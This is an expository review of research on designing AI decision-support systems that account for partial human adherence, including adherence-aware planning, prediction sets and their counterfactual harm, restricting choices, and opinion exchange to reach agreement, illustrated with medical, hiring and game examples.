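Ignoring the advice yields 0.5 and following all of it yields 0.55, but following it half the time yields 0.775. The system recommends the new drug, which is a good start, and the doctor knows how to continue, so mixing the two policies sometimes gets both steps right. Any adherence level between 5 and 100 per cent does better than either policy alone.

This is complementarity, but it depends on a flaw in the advice. The best possible plan, the new drug followed by the doctor's usual management, would earn 1.55. If either the recommended policy or the baseline policy is the best one available, no mixture of the two can improve on it. So when partial adherence outperforms both, the designer knows that the recommendations need correcting.

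### The same adherence level can produce different results

People might deviate from advice for many reasons, and a designer rarely knows which. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the best advice is often the same regardless. Their solution doesn't change whether people decide at random and independently in each period, with an average adherence of θ, or the designer plans for a worst case in which an opponent sets the adherence level, but never below θ. This holds whether the opponent can choose a different level for every state and period or must keep it constant over time, across states, or both.

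These results apply only to the best advice, and other recommendations can perform differently under each kind of deviation. An important exception is that advice designed for full compliance is still the best advice when each doctor decides once, at the start, whether to follow the whole plan or none of it. If 90 per cent of doctors choose to follow it, the return in the original example is 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. If every doctor instead follows each recommendation 90 per cent of the time, the return is 0.455. A hospital's records could show 90 per cent adherence in both cases, yet the plan helps in the first and does harm in the second.

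Nobody has established whether the same solution applies to other kinds of random behaviour that persist over time, such as a doctor who always follows the advice in some states and never in others. Another realistic case is a person who accepts only a limited number of changes to her routine. In that case, even calculating how badly a given plan could turn out is computationally hard, and the proof shows that approximating the answer closely is hard too.

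### Planning for the adherence that is likely

The most direct repair is to include the expected deviations in the calculation. A conventional planner works backwards through the example. A patient on the old drug will be stable in the next period, which is worth 1 at that point. A patient on the new drug gets the same plus 0.1, so the planner values state 2 at 1.1 and recommends it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet replace the consequences of each recommendation with the consequences of making it to someone who follows it with probability θ. At θ = 0.9, state 2 is worth

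0.1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.9,

which is less than 1, so the planner recommends the old drug. At θ = 0.96, state 2 is worth 1.02 and the new drug becomes the better recommendation. This adherence-aware decision process is no harder to solve than an ordinary one, since only the probabilities and rewards change.

If the model is right, its recommendations can never do worse than the baseline policy, because recommending the baseline is always an option. Higher adherence never hurts, provided that the designer updates the advice to match. The best advice stays the same over a range of adherence levels, then switches abruptly. The conventional plan, which assumes full adherence, is best when adherence is close enough to full.

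Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if a designer knows only that adherence lies within a range, planning for the lowest value gives the best guaranteed result. In the example, if the range is 90 to 100 per cent, recommending the new drug could gain as much as 0.05 or lose as much as 0.045. Planning for 90 per cent gives up the possible gain to rule out the loss. This is sensible if the loss is serious, but may be too cautious if full adherence is much more likely.

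### Staying silent

An advisory system can also withhold advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, give it this option at every step and let adherence depend on both the state and the recommendation. They then subtract a penalty, β, from the reward each time the system gives advice. The system advises only if advising now and following the best policy afterwards is worth at least β more than leaving the person alone until the end. A user who finds frequent advice annoying can raise β or set a limit, such as two pieces of advice per session.

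Chen and colleagues tested this in a video game in which a bird flies across a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player was greedy for stars and the other focused on avoiding walls. Both followed most recommendations with probability 0.9, but followed a recommendation to climb steeply with probability 0.7. With β = 0.3, the system gave advice mainly where each player needed it. It gave the greedy player almost no advice in the first part of the course, which had many stars and no walls, and mostly left the cautious player alone in the middle part, which was full of walls.

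Giving no advice may even work better than recommending what a person would do anyway. In this model, the probability that a person takes a recommended action equals her adherence to that recommendation, whatever her habits. If she would choose an action 95 per cent of the time without advice but follows advice 90 per cent of the time, recommending the action lowers the probability that she takes it from 95 to 90 per cent. Simulated players can't show whether real people react this way, so this needs to be tested in experiments.

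One of the learning methods starts by assuming full adherence and lowers its estimate as people decline advice. This is efficient in a game, where a crash harms no one, but in a hospital the first patients would receive recommendations made before the method had corrected its assumption.

### Estimating habits and compliance separately

To plan for deviations, a designer needs to know what people do without advice and how often advice changes it. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri estimate these separately in *Managing Human Agents with Compliance-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. Ordinary methods would treat the person as part of the environment. The compliance-aware version models the person with a baseline policy, which describes what they do without advice, and a compliance function, which gives the probability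 that they accept a given recommendation in a given situation.

People's decisions during periods without advice show their baseline policy. Suppose electric-car drivers charge to the right level in 20 cases out of 100 without advice and in 84 with it. They would have charged correctly in 20 cases anyway, so the advice changed 64 of the other 80 decisions, and compliance is 80 per cent. A designer can use the estimates of baseline policy and compliance to predict how people would respond to different advice without trying it on them first.

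When people follow advice only some of the time, the best action is sometimes not the best one to recommend. Suppose the best action is worth 10 but people accept it only 40 per cent of the time, while a simpler one is worth 8 and people accept it 80 per cent of the time. If people who refuse fall back on a habit worth 2, recommending the best action yields 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average, and the simpler one yields 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. But if the habit is worth 7, the best action is the better recommendation, by 8.2 to 7.8. Recommending the second-best action makes sense when people's habits are poor and they strongly resist the best one.

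A weakness of the rule that McLaughlin and Sinchaisri derive for such choices is that it values each action as if the person will act optimally from the next step on. In the five-state example with 90 per cent adherence, it would value the new drug at 0.55 and the old one at 0.5, and so recommend the new drug, leading the doctor into the trap. The calculation should instead value each state according to how the doctor is likely to behave later, as the adherence-aware process does. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri recognise the danger elsewhere in the paper and propose changing earlier recommendations so that people never reach decisions they handle badly.

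In one game, 490 participants drove an electric car along a route and chose where to charge it. Without advice, participants charged too much at the first stop (38 per cent of the battery on average, when 28 was best) and too little at a later one (22 per cent instead of 49). Their journeys took about 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible journey. Some then received precise advice, such as how far to charge, and others received broad advice, such as to charge for the next two segments.

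With precise advice, 82 per cent of choices came within five minutes of the best one, compared with 51 per cent with broad advice. McLaughlin and Sinchaisri call this compliance, but it counts all good choices, whether or not the advice caused them. Participants made their unaided choices in the first two rounds and their advised choices in the next three, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Comparing the two kinds of advice is more informative than looking at either figure alone, but the data don't show that the method can separate compliance from habit.

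### Advice for the cases in which people will use it

In the models above, an override is a lapse because the person knows nothing useful that the system doesn't. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) let the person have private information. They consider a manager who decides whether to hire an applicant and who receives a recommendation to hire, a recommendation not to hire, or no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes her toward the opposite decision. Her behaviour then depends on what she would decide without a recommendation and whether she would comply with one. A recommendation matters only for applicants for whom it would change her decision, so the designer should choose the one that is right for them, even if it is wrong for applicants in general.

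They tested this idea with 1,083 online participants, who each decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew each applicant's role but not their personality type, while the algorithm had data on the type but not the role. Every engineer was a good hire, compared with 60 per cent of sales applicants and 40 per cent of communications applicants.

Personality type E shows how the designs differ. The published proportions imply that five applicants had this type. The two engineers among them were good hires, but only one of the other three was. An algorithm that tries to be right as often as possible therefore recommends hiring all five. But participants hardly need advice about engineers. If they hire every engineer and follow the algorithm for everyone else, this recommendation leads to one good hire and two bad ones among the other three. Recommending against type E leads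 to better decisions about those three, although it is wrong about both engineers.

McLaughlin and Spiess call the first algorithm predictive and the second complementary. On its own, the predictive algorithm is right for 76 per cent of the 25 applicants and the complementary algorithm for 72 per cent. With a person who always hires engineers and otherwise follows the advice, the predictive algorithm would lead to 84 per cent correct decisions and the complementary algorithm to 88 per cent. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested versions that gave no recommendation for types B and C, leaving participants to use what they knew about the role.

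| Algorithm | Recommends hiring | Recommends not hiring | No recommendation | Correct decisions by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | All types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | | 81.6% |
| Predictive with silence | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary with silence | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

Participants with the complementary algorithm did better than participants without advice and than any algorithm could do alone. They also overrode its advice in 25.6 per cent of cases, compared with 19.7 per cent for participants with the predictive algorithm, so an employer that chose the algorithm people followed more often would have chosen the worse one.

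Withholding recommendations helped less than theory predicts. With the last algorithm in the table, someone who used all the available information perfectly would have made only one mistake, but participants got about a fifth of the decisions wrong. When they had no recommendation, they often seemed to hire in proportion to the share of good applicants in a role, instead of always hiring sales applicants and never hiring communications applicants. The results of withholding a recommendation depend on how well people decide on their own, and participants decided inconsistently.

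### Do the assumptions behind the repairs hold?

The designers of the hiring experiment knew exactly how role, personality type and ability were related, which employers don't. McLaughlin and Spiess also asked what a designer without that knowledge could work out from the decisions of participants who had no advice. Their method identifies types of applicant about whom people often make mistakes and recommends the opposite decision. It produces the complementary algorithm only if the designer assumes that people are much more likely to comply when they would otherwise have been wrong. With a weaker assumption, it produces the predictive algorithm or a version with silence. The designer can't tell from unaided decisions which assumption is correct.

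Data on how people respond to advice can help, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that only cases in which the advice differs from a person's habits show whether she follows it. The resulting estimate may be too imprecise to use. If doctors follow the advice on managing the new drug in 190 of 200 cases, the estimated adherence rate is 95 per cent, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. The new drug is harmful at some rates in that range and beneficial at others. Planning for the lowest rate would mean recommending the old drug, and there would then be no new cases to improve the estimate.

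Adherence may also depend on the advice itself. If a designer changes the recommendations to account for people following only 80 per cent of them, people may follow a different share of the new ones. Models in which adherence varies with the recommended action cover part of this problem, but people may also respond to the rule as a whole. For example, they may give less weight to a recommendation to hire if the algorithm recommends nearly everyone.

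The hiring experiment provides evidence of such an effect. McLaughlin and Spiess describe a method that picks, for each personality type, the recommendation that led to the most correct decisions in any group. This gives the best combination if people respond to a recommendation in the same way whichever algorithm it comes from. The method selected the predictive algorithm with silence. Participants who used that algorithm made 78.8 per cent of decisions correctly, 2.8 percentage points fewer than those with the complementary algorithm. Given the published margins of error, this difference is hard to attribute to chance, so people probably responded to the algorithm as a whole. Designers who combine the most successful parts of old advice should therefore test the result before relying on it.

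Adherence and habits can also change over time. Trust can rise or fall with experience, and advice can change how people act when they later have none. In the charging game, participants who had received broad advice later did better on their own than those who had received precise advice. A plan based on last year's baseline policy may assume habits that people no longer have. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest re-estimating adherence as new data arrive, but they expect a full model of how advice and trust influence each other to be too complex to solve for problems with many steps.

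### Is second-best advice honest?

A doctor who reads "recommended treatment: old drug" will probably take this to mean that the old drug is best for the patient. If the system rates the new drug higher but predicts that she will mismanage it, the recommendation misleads her about the medicine. It also hides the prediction about her, so she can't dispute it or learn the skill she lacks. A careful doctor who would have followed every step is also steered away from the better treatment because of how her colleagues behave.

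The case for giving patients second-best advice that they will follow is that their health matters more than the completeness of the recommendation. A physiotherapist may prescribe two exercises that a patient will do instead of six that he won't, and few people would call that dishonest. It would be deceptive, though, to present the second-best advice as the best, and a patient who asked whether more exercises would help would expect a truthful answer.

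Showing people how an algorithm works need not make its advice less effective. In the hiring experiment, participants could see the algorithm's full rule next to every decision, along with a note that the algorithm had no information about the applicant's role. The complementary algorithm still produced the best results. The differences between the algorithms were clearer among participants who answered every question about their algorithm correctly, and largely disappeared among the 376 of 961 advice recipients who got at least one wrong. This suggests people need to understand such advice to benefit from it, although those who answered correctly may also have been more attentive.

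None of these studies tested advice that a designer had weakened because people would refuse something better. People who learn that a system has offered them an easier option may start to discount its other recommendations. In the five-state case, though, the system could avoid choosing between a harmful recommendation and a misleading one. It could tell the doctor that the new drug is slightly better if she also follows the new instructions for managing it, and that otherwise the old drug is safer. She knows better than the designer whether she will follow them. The hospital could also teach her how to manage patients on the new drug. Once her habits lead to state 4 instead of state 5, prescribing it is better at any adherence level, and the system can simply recommend the best treatment.

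## Does limiting people's choices work better than trusting them to weigh advice?

In the five-state example, the hospital could remove the harmful way of managing the new drug from the options on the doctor's screen instead of teaching her to manage the drug. When a system restricts choices, users don't have to be persuaded or judge when to trust it. But this works only if the remaining options include a good one.

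### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a common method for shortening a list of options while controlling how often the right one is missing. It starts with a classifier, a model that gives each possible answer a probability. Suppose a classifier distinguishes four skin conditions. The designer runs it on past cases with known diagnoses, called the calibration set, and scores each case:

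score = 1 − the probability the classifier gave to the right diagnosis.

Nine past cases might have the scores 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.95. The designer chooses α, the share of lists that may omit the right answer. With m past cases, the cut-off is the score whose position, counting from the lowest, is (m + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If α is 0.2, this is the eighth score, 0.70. A new patient's list contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, and therefore a probability of at least 30 per cent.

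If the new patient resembles the earlier ones, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth when placed among the other nine. Eight of those ranks are at or below the cut-off, so the list includes the right diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be long.

Suppose the classifier gives the new patient a 48 per cent chance of eczema, 33 per cent of psoriasis, 12 per cent of ringworm and 7 per cent of scabies.

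| Lists that may omit the right answer (α) | Cut-off | Lowest probability allowed | The patient's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 5% | All four |
| 20% | 0.70 | 30% | Eczema, psoriasis |
| 30% | 0.58 | 42% | Eczema |
| 40% | 0.45 | 55% | Empty |

Shorter lists make the choice easier but omit the right answer more often. If people must choose from the list, their accuracy is the share of lists that contain the right answer, multiplied by how often people pick it when it is there. Suppose long lists contain the right answer in 95 per cent of cases, and people pick it from those lists 82 per cent of the time. Their accuracy is 78 per cent. If shorter lists contain it in 90 per cent of cases and people pick it 94 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 85 per cent. If very short lists contain it in 75 per cent of cases and people pick it 99 per cent of the time, accuracy falls to 74 per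 cent.

The guaranteed 80 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With only nine past cases, the true figure for a particular cut-off could easily be 60 or 95 per cent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to use ones that are too small.

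Limits on rare, serious errors are especially hard to certify. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tried to certify limits on severe errors in three medical imaging settings, but none had enough severe cases to support a limit of 1 per cent. Even with no observed errors, a designer needs about 300 severe cases to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

### Must people stay on the list?

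A strict system accepts only answers on its list, while a lenient one shows the same list but lets people choose something else. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared the two with 2,751 online participants, who made 194,407 predictions as they sorted 1,200 photographs, blurred by digital noise, into 16 categories such as bear, truck and oven. In the lenient version, the list ended with "Other", which opened up the remaining categories.

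Participants without a list were right 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.8 per cent for the classifier. Participants were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every competitive cut-off. At the loosest settings, the two versions' results converged because many lists were empty, and participants could then choose from all 16 categories in both.

Choosing an answer outside the list can help only if the list omits the right answer, and most lists include it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 lists do. If people go outside the list in 8 per cent of those 900 cases, and would have been right three-quarters of the time had they stayed, they lose 54 correct answers. If they also go outside the list in half of the other 100 cases, and find the right answer 60 per cent of the time, they gain 30. They would therefore get more answers right by always choosing from the list,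 even though they are over six times as likely to go outside it when it omits the right answer.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain their result with a similar count. In the lenient version, participants gave the correct answer when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the correct one was on it. Some of those wrong answers came from the list itself, which also happens in the strict version, so the count doesn't isolate the harm from choosing answers outside the list. The difference in overall accuracy between the two versions is better evidence.

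The study also tested a way to find the best cut-off without a model of how people behave. With 120 calibration images there are only 120 possible cut-offs, but trying each one would be slow. The researchers assume that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also have picked it from a shorter list that contains it. One answer therefore shows how the person would have done with many other cut-offs. The program starts in the middle and discards at least half of the remaining cut-offs each time, so about seven answers can give some information about all 120.

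The experiment shows that a compulsory list can work better than an optional one, but it didn't include ordinary advice, such as a single answer with a confidence score. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear account of how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

### When the list makes a right person wrong

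When a strict list omits the right answer, the person choosing from it is certain to be wrong, even if she would have been right on her own. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call it counterfactual harm when she would have been right on her own, and propose a way to limit how often it happens.

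Their method needs only records of what people decided without the system. Suppose a designer has 1,000 such decisions and works out which answers the list would have contained.

| | Right answer on the list | Right answer omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Person right alone | 730 | 30 |
| Person wrong alone | 180 | 60 |

The list would have harmed at least 30 of the 1,000 decisions, and exactly 30 if it would not have misled any of the 730 people in the top left cell. The exact figure relies on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that removing wrong options never turns a person's right answer into a wrong one. This could fail if, for example, someone who recognises a dog among 16 categories starts to doubt herself when the list offers only "dog" and "bear". Nobody can test the assumption directly, because a person who has already judged an image can't judge it again as if seeing it for the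 first time.

If the assumption holds, the designer can set a limit on harm and choose the shortest lists that respect it. Let n be the number of past decisions and k the number in which the person was right but the list would have omitted her answer. The rule is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 999 past decisions and a limit of 1 per cent, k can be at most nine. If future cases resemble the past ones, the expected rate of harm in them is then no more than 1 per cent.

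A weaker, testable assumption is that shortening a list that still contains the right answer doesn't lower the average success rate for a given image. Some people may then go from right to wrong, but only if at least as many go from wrong to right. In the table, only 180 people could go from wrong to right, so at most 180 could go the other way. Harm therefore affects between 30 and 210 decisions in 1,000. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that this range is often wide in practice.

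They also found that maximising accuracy conflicted with limiting harm. Some harm occurred whenever the lists excluded anything, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1 per cent limit on harm. The method treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it doesn't distinguish a missed melanoma from a confusion between two harmless rashes. Because it limits only the average harm, harm could be concentrated in one group of patients.

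Ordinary advice causes counterfactual harm too, as it did when people in *Beyond AI advice* gave up right answers for wrong ones. But only a strict list can prevent a person from giving an answer they know is right, because the list leaves it out. A patient harmed in this way has a stronger complaint than one whose doctor was persuaded by bad advice.

### Restricting each step of a plan

Strict lists are appealing when each decision affects the next, because they can stop people from abandoning a plan halfway, as the doctor in the five-state example did.

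*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach in a forest-fire game. In each turn, participants chose one burning square on a 10-by-10 grid to extinguish, while the fire spread at random. An AI agent scored every burning square from 0 to 1. The system added a small random bonus to all scores except the highest, then let participants choose only squares whose scores were within ε of the highest. With ε at 0, the agent effectively made every choice, and with ε at 1, participants could choose any burning square.

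The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. At the best setting, with ε around 0.1, participants scored 29.65 per cent better than those without restrictions and 2.31 per cent better than the agent alone. The larger gain is mostly due to the strength of the agent, which easily beat unaided participants. People added a little to what the agent achieved alone, but the 2.31 per cent may be slightly too high, because the researchers seem to have picked the best of about 45 settings using the same games.

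Because the method's settings range from full automation to full freedom for the person, the best setting can't do worse on average than either the person or the agent alone. But finding that setting took thousands of plays of what the researchers call a toy game, where a bad setting harmed no one.

### Limiting the machine instead of the person

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) let the person write the first list of possible answers. The AI system may then remove entries or add new ones. The user sets limits on how often the system may drop a right answer that the person had listed and how often it may fail to add a right answer that the person had missed.

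They prove that the shortest lists within these limits use two cut-offs. For example, a diagnosis the doctor proposed might stay on the list if its probability is at least 2 per cent, while one she did not propose would need at least 20 per cent to be added. This gives her judgement some weight without making it final.

In *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), a person and an AI exchange lists and messages over several rounds. Users can define when the person counts as having had the right answer, for example when she has listed it once or in two consecutive rounds.

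The program adjusts its cut-offs after every case. Suppose the limit on dropped answers is 5 per cent. Each time the system drops a right answer, it relaxes the cut-off by 19 times as much as it tightens it after a case without such an error. The cut-off can therefore hold steady only if errors occur in about one case in 20. If η is the size of the adjustments, the average error rate after T cases is at most

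5% + (1 + η) / (ηT).

With η = 0.05, this is 7.1 per cent after 1,000 cases and approaches 5 per cent over time. The guarantee does not depend on how people behave, so it holds even if they write different lists because they have learned what the system tends to add. But the program must be given the right answer after each case, and a tumour board may never find out what it was.

The guarantee applies to the system's lists, and people remain free to ignore them. Noorani and colleagues tested how the lists affect final answers with 50 online participants, who each completed 20 trials. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it contained, giving a range of three numbers. They then saw the AI system's list, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their range. Each trial ended with a final list and the participant's final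 answer.

In the version with a 5 per cent limit on dropped answers, participants whose first range included the right number abandoned that number in 5.1 per cent of trials when the system had kept it, and in 35.3 per cent when the system had dropped it. Some of this difference may be because the system made its errors on harder images. The researchers assigned participants to versions at random, so comparing versions avoids that problem. Participants whose system had a looser limit of 30 per cent gave up right answers more often, but with only about 17 people per version, the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also simulated medical diagnosis, but a language model played the doctor.

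### What people lose when options disappear

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) asked 274 online participants to oversee a delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants saw six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. Depending on their group, they could select one, two, four or all six. An AI system had supposedly greyed out the rest.

Participants with a single option felt less autonomous than every other group and found the task less meaningful than those with two or six options did, but their motivation did not differ. The gap in perceived autonomy between participants with one option and those with six grew from about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale after the first emergency to 0.9 after the ninth.

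Participants with one option were also faster and more accurate. But the experiment's design guaranteed their accuracy, because the only available action was always the right one until the last emergency, which nobody could solve. Among the other groups, people who felt more autonomous made better decisions. That might mean that autonomy improves performance, or that people feel more in control when things go well.

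Having two options seems to have preserved most of the sense of choice. This is encouraging for prediction sets, but only when they contain more than one option. A more accurate classifier produces more sets with a single option, and a strict system then decides those cases alone, even though the person still has to click and may have to sign.

People can also find ways around a restriction. Faas and colleagues cite a study of loan officers who entered applicants' data into an AI system and passed on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to influence them. A strict protocol doesn't depend on people following advice, but it still depends on them entering honest data.

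### Keeping the AI system's answer out of sight

A milder remedy lets people choose any option but changes when, or whether, they see the AI system's answer. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared such protocols using the four clinical studies that also appear in *Under what influence*. Clinicians saw the advice either before giving their own answer (AI-first) or after (human-first).

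In a displaced protocol, clinicians never see the AI system's answer. If the first clinician and the system agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case without seeing either opinion, and the majority answer is final. The table shows the accuracy of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Knee scans | Heart traces (ECG) | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
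| Clinicians alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| AI-first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displaced | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The displaced protocol performed best in three of the four studies, although its lead over human-first for spinal X-rays was too small to be reliable. It did badly on heart traces because the clinicians, many of them inexperienced, were right only 54 per cent of the time, so asking a second one was little better than chance.

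AI-first protocols did better than human-first protocols in both studies that compared them, although the latter are a popular safeguard against over-reliance. Clinicians who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Human-first protocols do let them practise judging for themselves, a benefit that accuracy in a single session doesn't measure.

No clinician actually worked under the displaced protocol. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing answers at random from those the clinicians had already given. Their formula for predicting its accuracy is

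HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H,

where H is the accuracy of clinicians and A that of the AI system. The terms cover agreement on the right answer, a second clinician who sides with the system when it is right, and one who sides with the first clinician when the system is wrong. The formula assumes that the second clinician's errors are independent of the first's. For knee scans it gives 87 per cent, which matches the simulation. For endoscopy the researchers' prediction was 89 per cent and the simulation gave 85, perhaps because some videos are hard for everyone.

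The displaced protocol can also cause counterfactual harm. For knee scans, the formula implies that the first clinician is right but the system and the second clinician are both wrong in 3.6 per cent of cases (0.76 × 0.20 × 0.24). The protocol corrects the first clinician's mistake in 14.6 per cent of cases. Unlike a strict list, it never forces a clinician to give an answer she believes is wrong. However, it requires a second opinion in about a third of knee cases, and the first clinician may learn nothing from being overruled.

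### From blurred photographs to professional responsibility

The evidence for strict lists comes from people who had little reason to choose an answer outside them. Volunteers looking at blurred photographs had no information that the classifier lacked, whereas a dermatologist may know that the patient has just returned from the tropics and could infer from this that the right diagnosis is missing from the list. In the earlier calculation, leaving the list reduced the number of correct answers because people too often left lists that contained the right one. Experts with relevant private information could do better, but nobody has shown that they do. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with doctors but note that these would be expensive; their own study, without experts, cost £7,150.

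Sorting photographs into 16 categories also meets conditions that medical diagnosis often doesn't. Every image had one agreed answer, that answer was among the 16, and new images resembled the calibration set. The list can't include a diagnosis that the classifier never learned, however low the designer sets α. If a hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease spreads, the coverage guarantee may no longer hold.

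The closest medical evidence that Straitouri and colleagues cite is a study of a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses who used it improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This supports showing clinicians a list, but not forbidding them to choose a diagnosis outside it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that earlier work on prediction sets considered only one model and one expert, so evidence is also missing for groups, such as a tumour board, that have to choose from a list.

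A doctor who is legally responsible for a diagnosis has a further objection to a strict list. She would be held responsible for a choice that she couldn't have made differently, and a duty to exercise her own discretion might prevent her from using such a list. This objection would apply even if the lists were very good, so the accuracy gains from image labelling don't resolve it.

A hospital could combine the two remedies by letting a doctor choose a diagnosis outside the list only if a colleague, who has seen neither the list nor her answer, reaches the same diagnosis. This would prevent many of the cases where a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis on the list, while still letting doctors overrule the list when it is wrong. None of these studies tested this rule, and it would work less well if the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

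## Can a person and a model reach agreement by exchanging opinions?

A strict list prevents a dermatologist from using knowledge that the model lacks, such as her patient's recent trip to the tropics. If she and the model exchange opinions instead, her estimate can convey some of that knowledge, and each can revise their estimate in response to the other's. Under certain assumptions, such an exchange provably ends in agreement. The assumptions about the model are easier to satisfy than those about the dermatologist.

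### Why rational people cannot agree to disagree

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot "agree to disagree" if they have a common prior, reason perfectly and have common knowledge of each other's opinions. A common prior means that they assigned the same probabilities to everything before either saw any private evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of Alice and Bob, who each estimate the chance of rain. For their estimates to be common knowledge, Bob must know Alice's estimate, Alice must know that he knows it, and so on without end. Their estimates must then be equal, even if neither knows anything about the evidence the other has seen.

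The proof works because a rational person's opinion is evidence. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 60 per cent and a colleague puts it at 30, each can infer that the other has seen something. *Review we can't disagree forever*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with haggling. Hagglers would settle on 45 per cent, but two rational doctors might settle on 80 if each had noticed a different warning sign.

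People rarely reason like this. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson imagines that Bob sees a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers existing by 2050, while Alice sees a 90 per cent chance. After telling Bob her estimate, Alice should expect his new one to be 90 per cent on average, not the 10 or 15 per cent he might give out of politeness.

Aaronson also showed that if such people take turns stating their current estimates, they come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after roughly 1/(δε²) messages. This number doesn't depend on how much they know, and it stays about the same if each message is only a two-bit summary. Calculating what to say is much harder, and Aaronson's procedure for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he admits is impractical.

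### A conversation with a model

Collina and colleagues replace the assumptions of perfect reasoning and a common prior with a condition that a computer can satisfy. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within a month and sets ε to 0.1.

1. The model examines its data on the patient and predicts a 30 per cent chance.
2. The doctor, who has examined the patient, replies with 60 per cent.
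3. The two numbers are more than ten percentage points apart, so the model revises its prediction to 45 per cent.
4. The doctor revises hers to 50 per cent. They are now within ε of each other, so the conversation ends and her number stands.
5. A month later, both learn whether the patient came back, and the algorithm uses the outcome to adjust the model's replies in later conversations.

The condition is called conversation calibration. Ordinary calibration would require 45 per cent of patients to return among all those for whom the model says 45 per cent. Conversation calibration requires this separately for each number the doctor might have stated just before. In symbols, the model must satisfy

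Σ 1[model says v in round k] × 1[doctor said v′ in round k − 1] × (v − y) = 0

for every v, v′ and round k in which it speaks. The sum covers all patients whose conversation reaches round k. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. The doctor must satisfy the same condition in her rounds. In practice, the definition groups similar numbers together and allows small errors.

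This condition forces the two towards agreement because a calibrated reply that differs from the last number is more accurate on average. If 45 per cent of all the patients for whom the doctor said 60 per cent and the model then said 45 return, the model's average squared error is lower than the doctor's by (0.60 − 0.45)², or 0.0225. In general, each reply that differs from the last number by more than ε reduces the squared error by at least ε² on average. As long as more than a share δ of patients are still in dispute, the average over all patients falls by at least ε²δ per round. Squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

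Doctors may prefer to say what they would do instead of giving a number, so in another version the doctor and the model exchange only the action each rates best. They stop when each rates the other's choice within ε of the best, on a scale of usefulness from 0 to 1. Usefulness rises by about εδ in each round before they stop, which limits the exchange to about 1/(εδ) rounds.

### What 1,000 rounds would mean for a clinic

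With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limits are 100 rounds for actions and 1,000 for numbers, which is more than any doctor would exchange about one patient. These are worst-case limits that hold for any sequence of patients, not estimates of how long a typical conversation lasts.

A clinic can often calculate a smaller maximum number of rounds for itself. If a tenth of patients return, predicting 10 per cent for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.09. If a conversation starts with that error and each round reduces it by 0.001, there can be at most 90 rounds instead of 1,000, and the actual number could be far smaller.

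The limit also allows one patient in ten to remain in dispute and doesn't identify which. Agreement within ten percentage points may be useless. In breast screening, where about one woman in a hundred has cancer, estimates of 1 and 10 per cent would count as agreement, even though 10 per cent would justify a recall and 1 per cent might not. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point (ε = 0.01) solves this but raises the general limit to 100,000 rounds.

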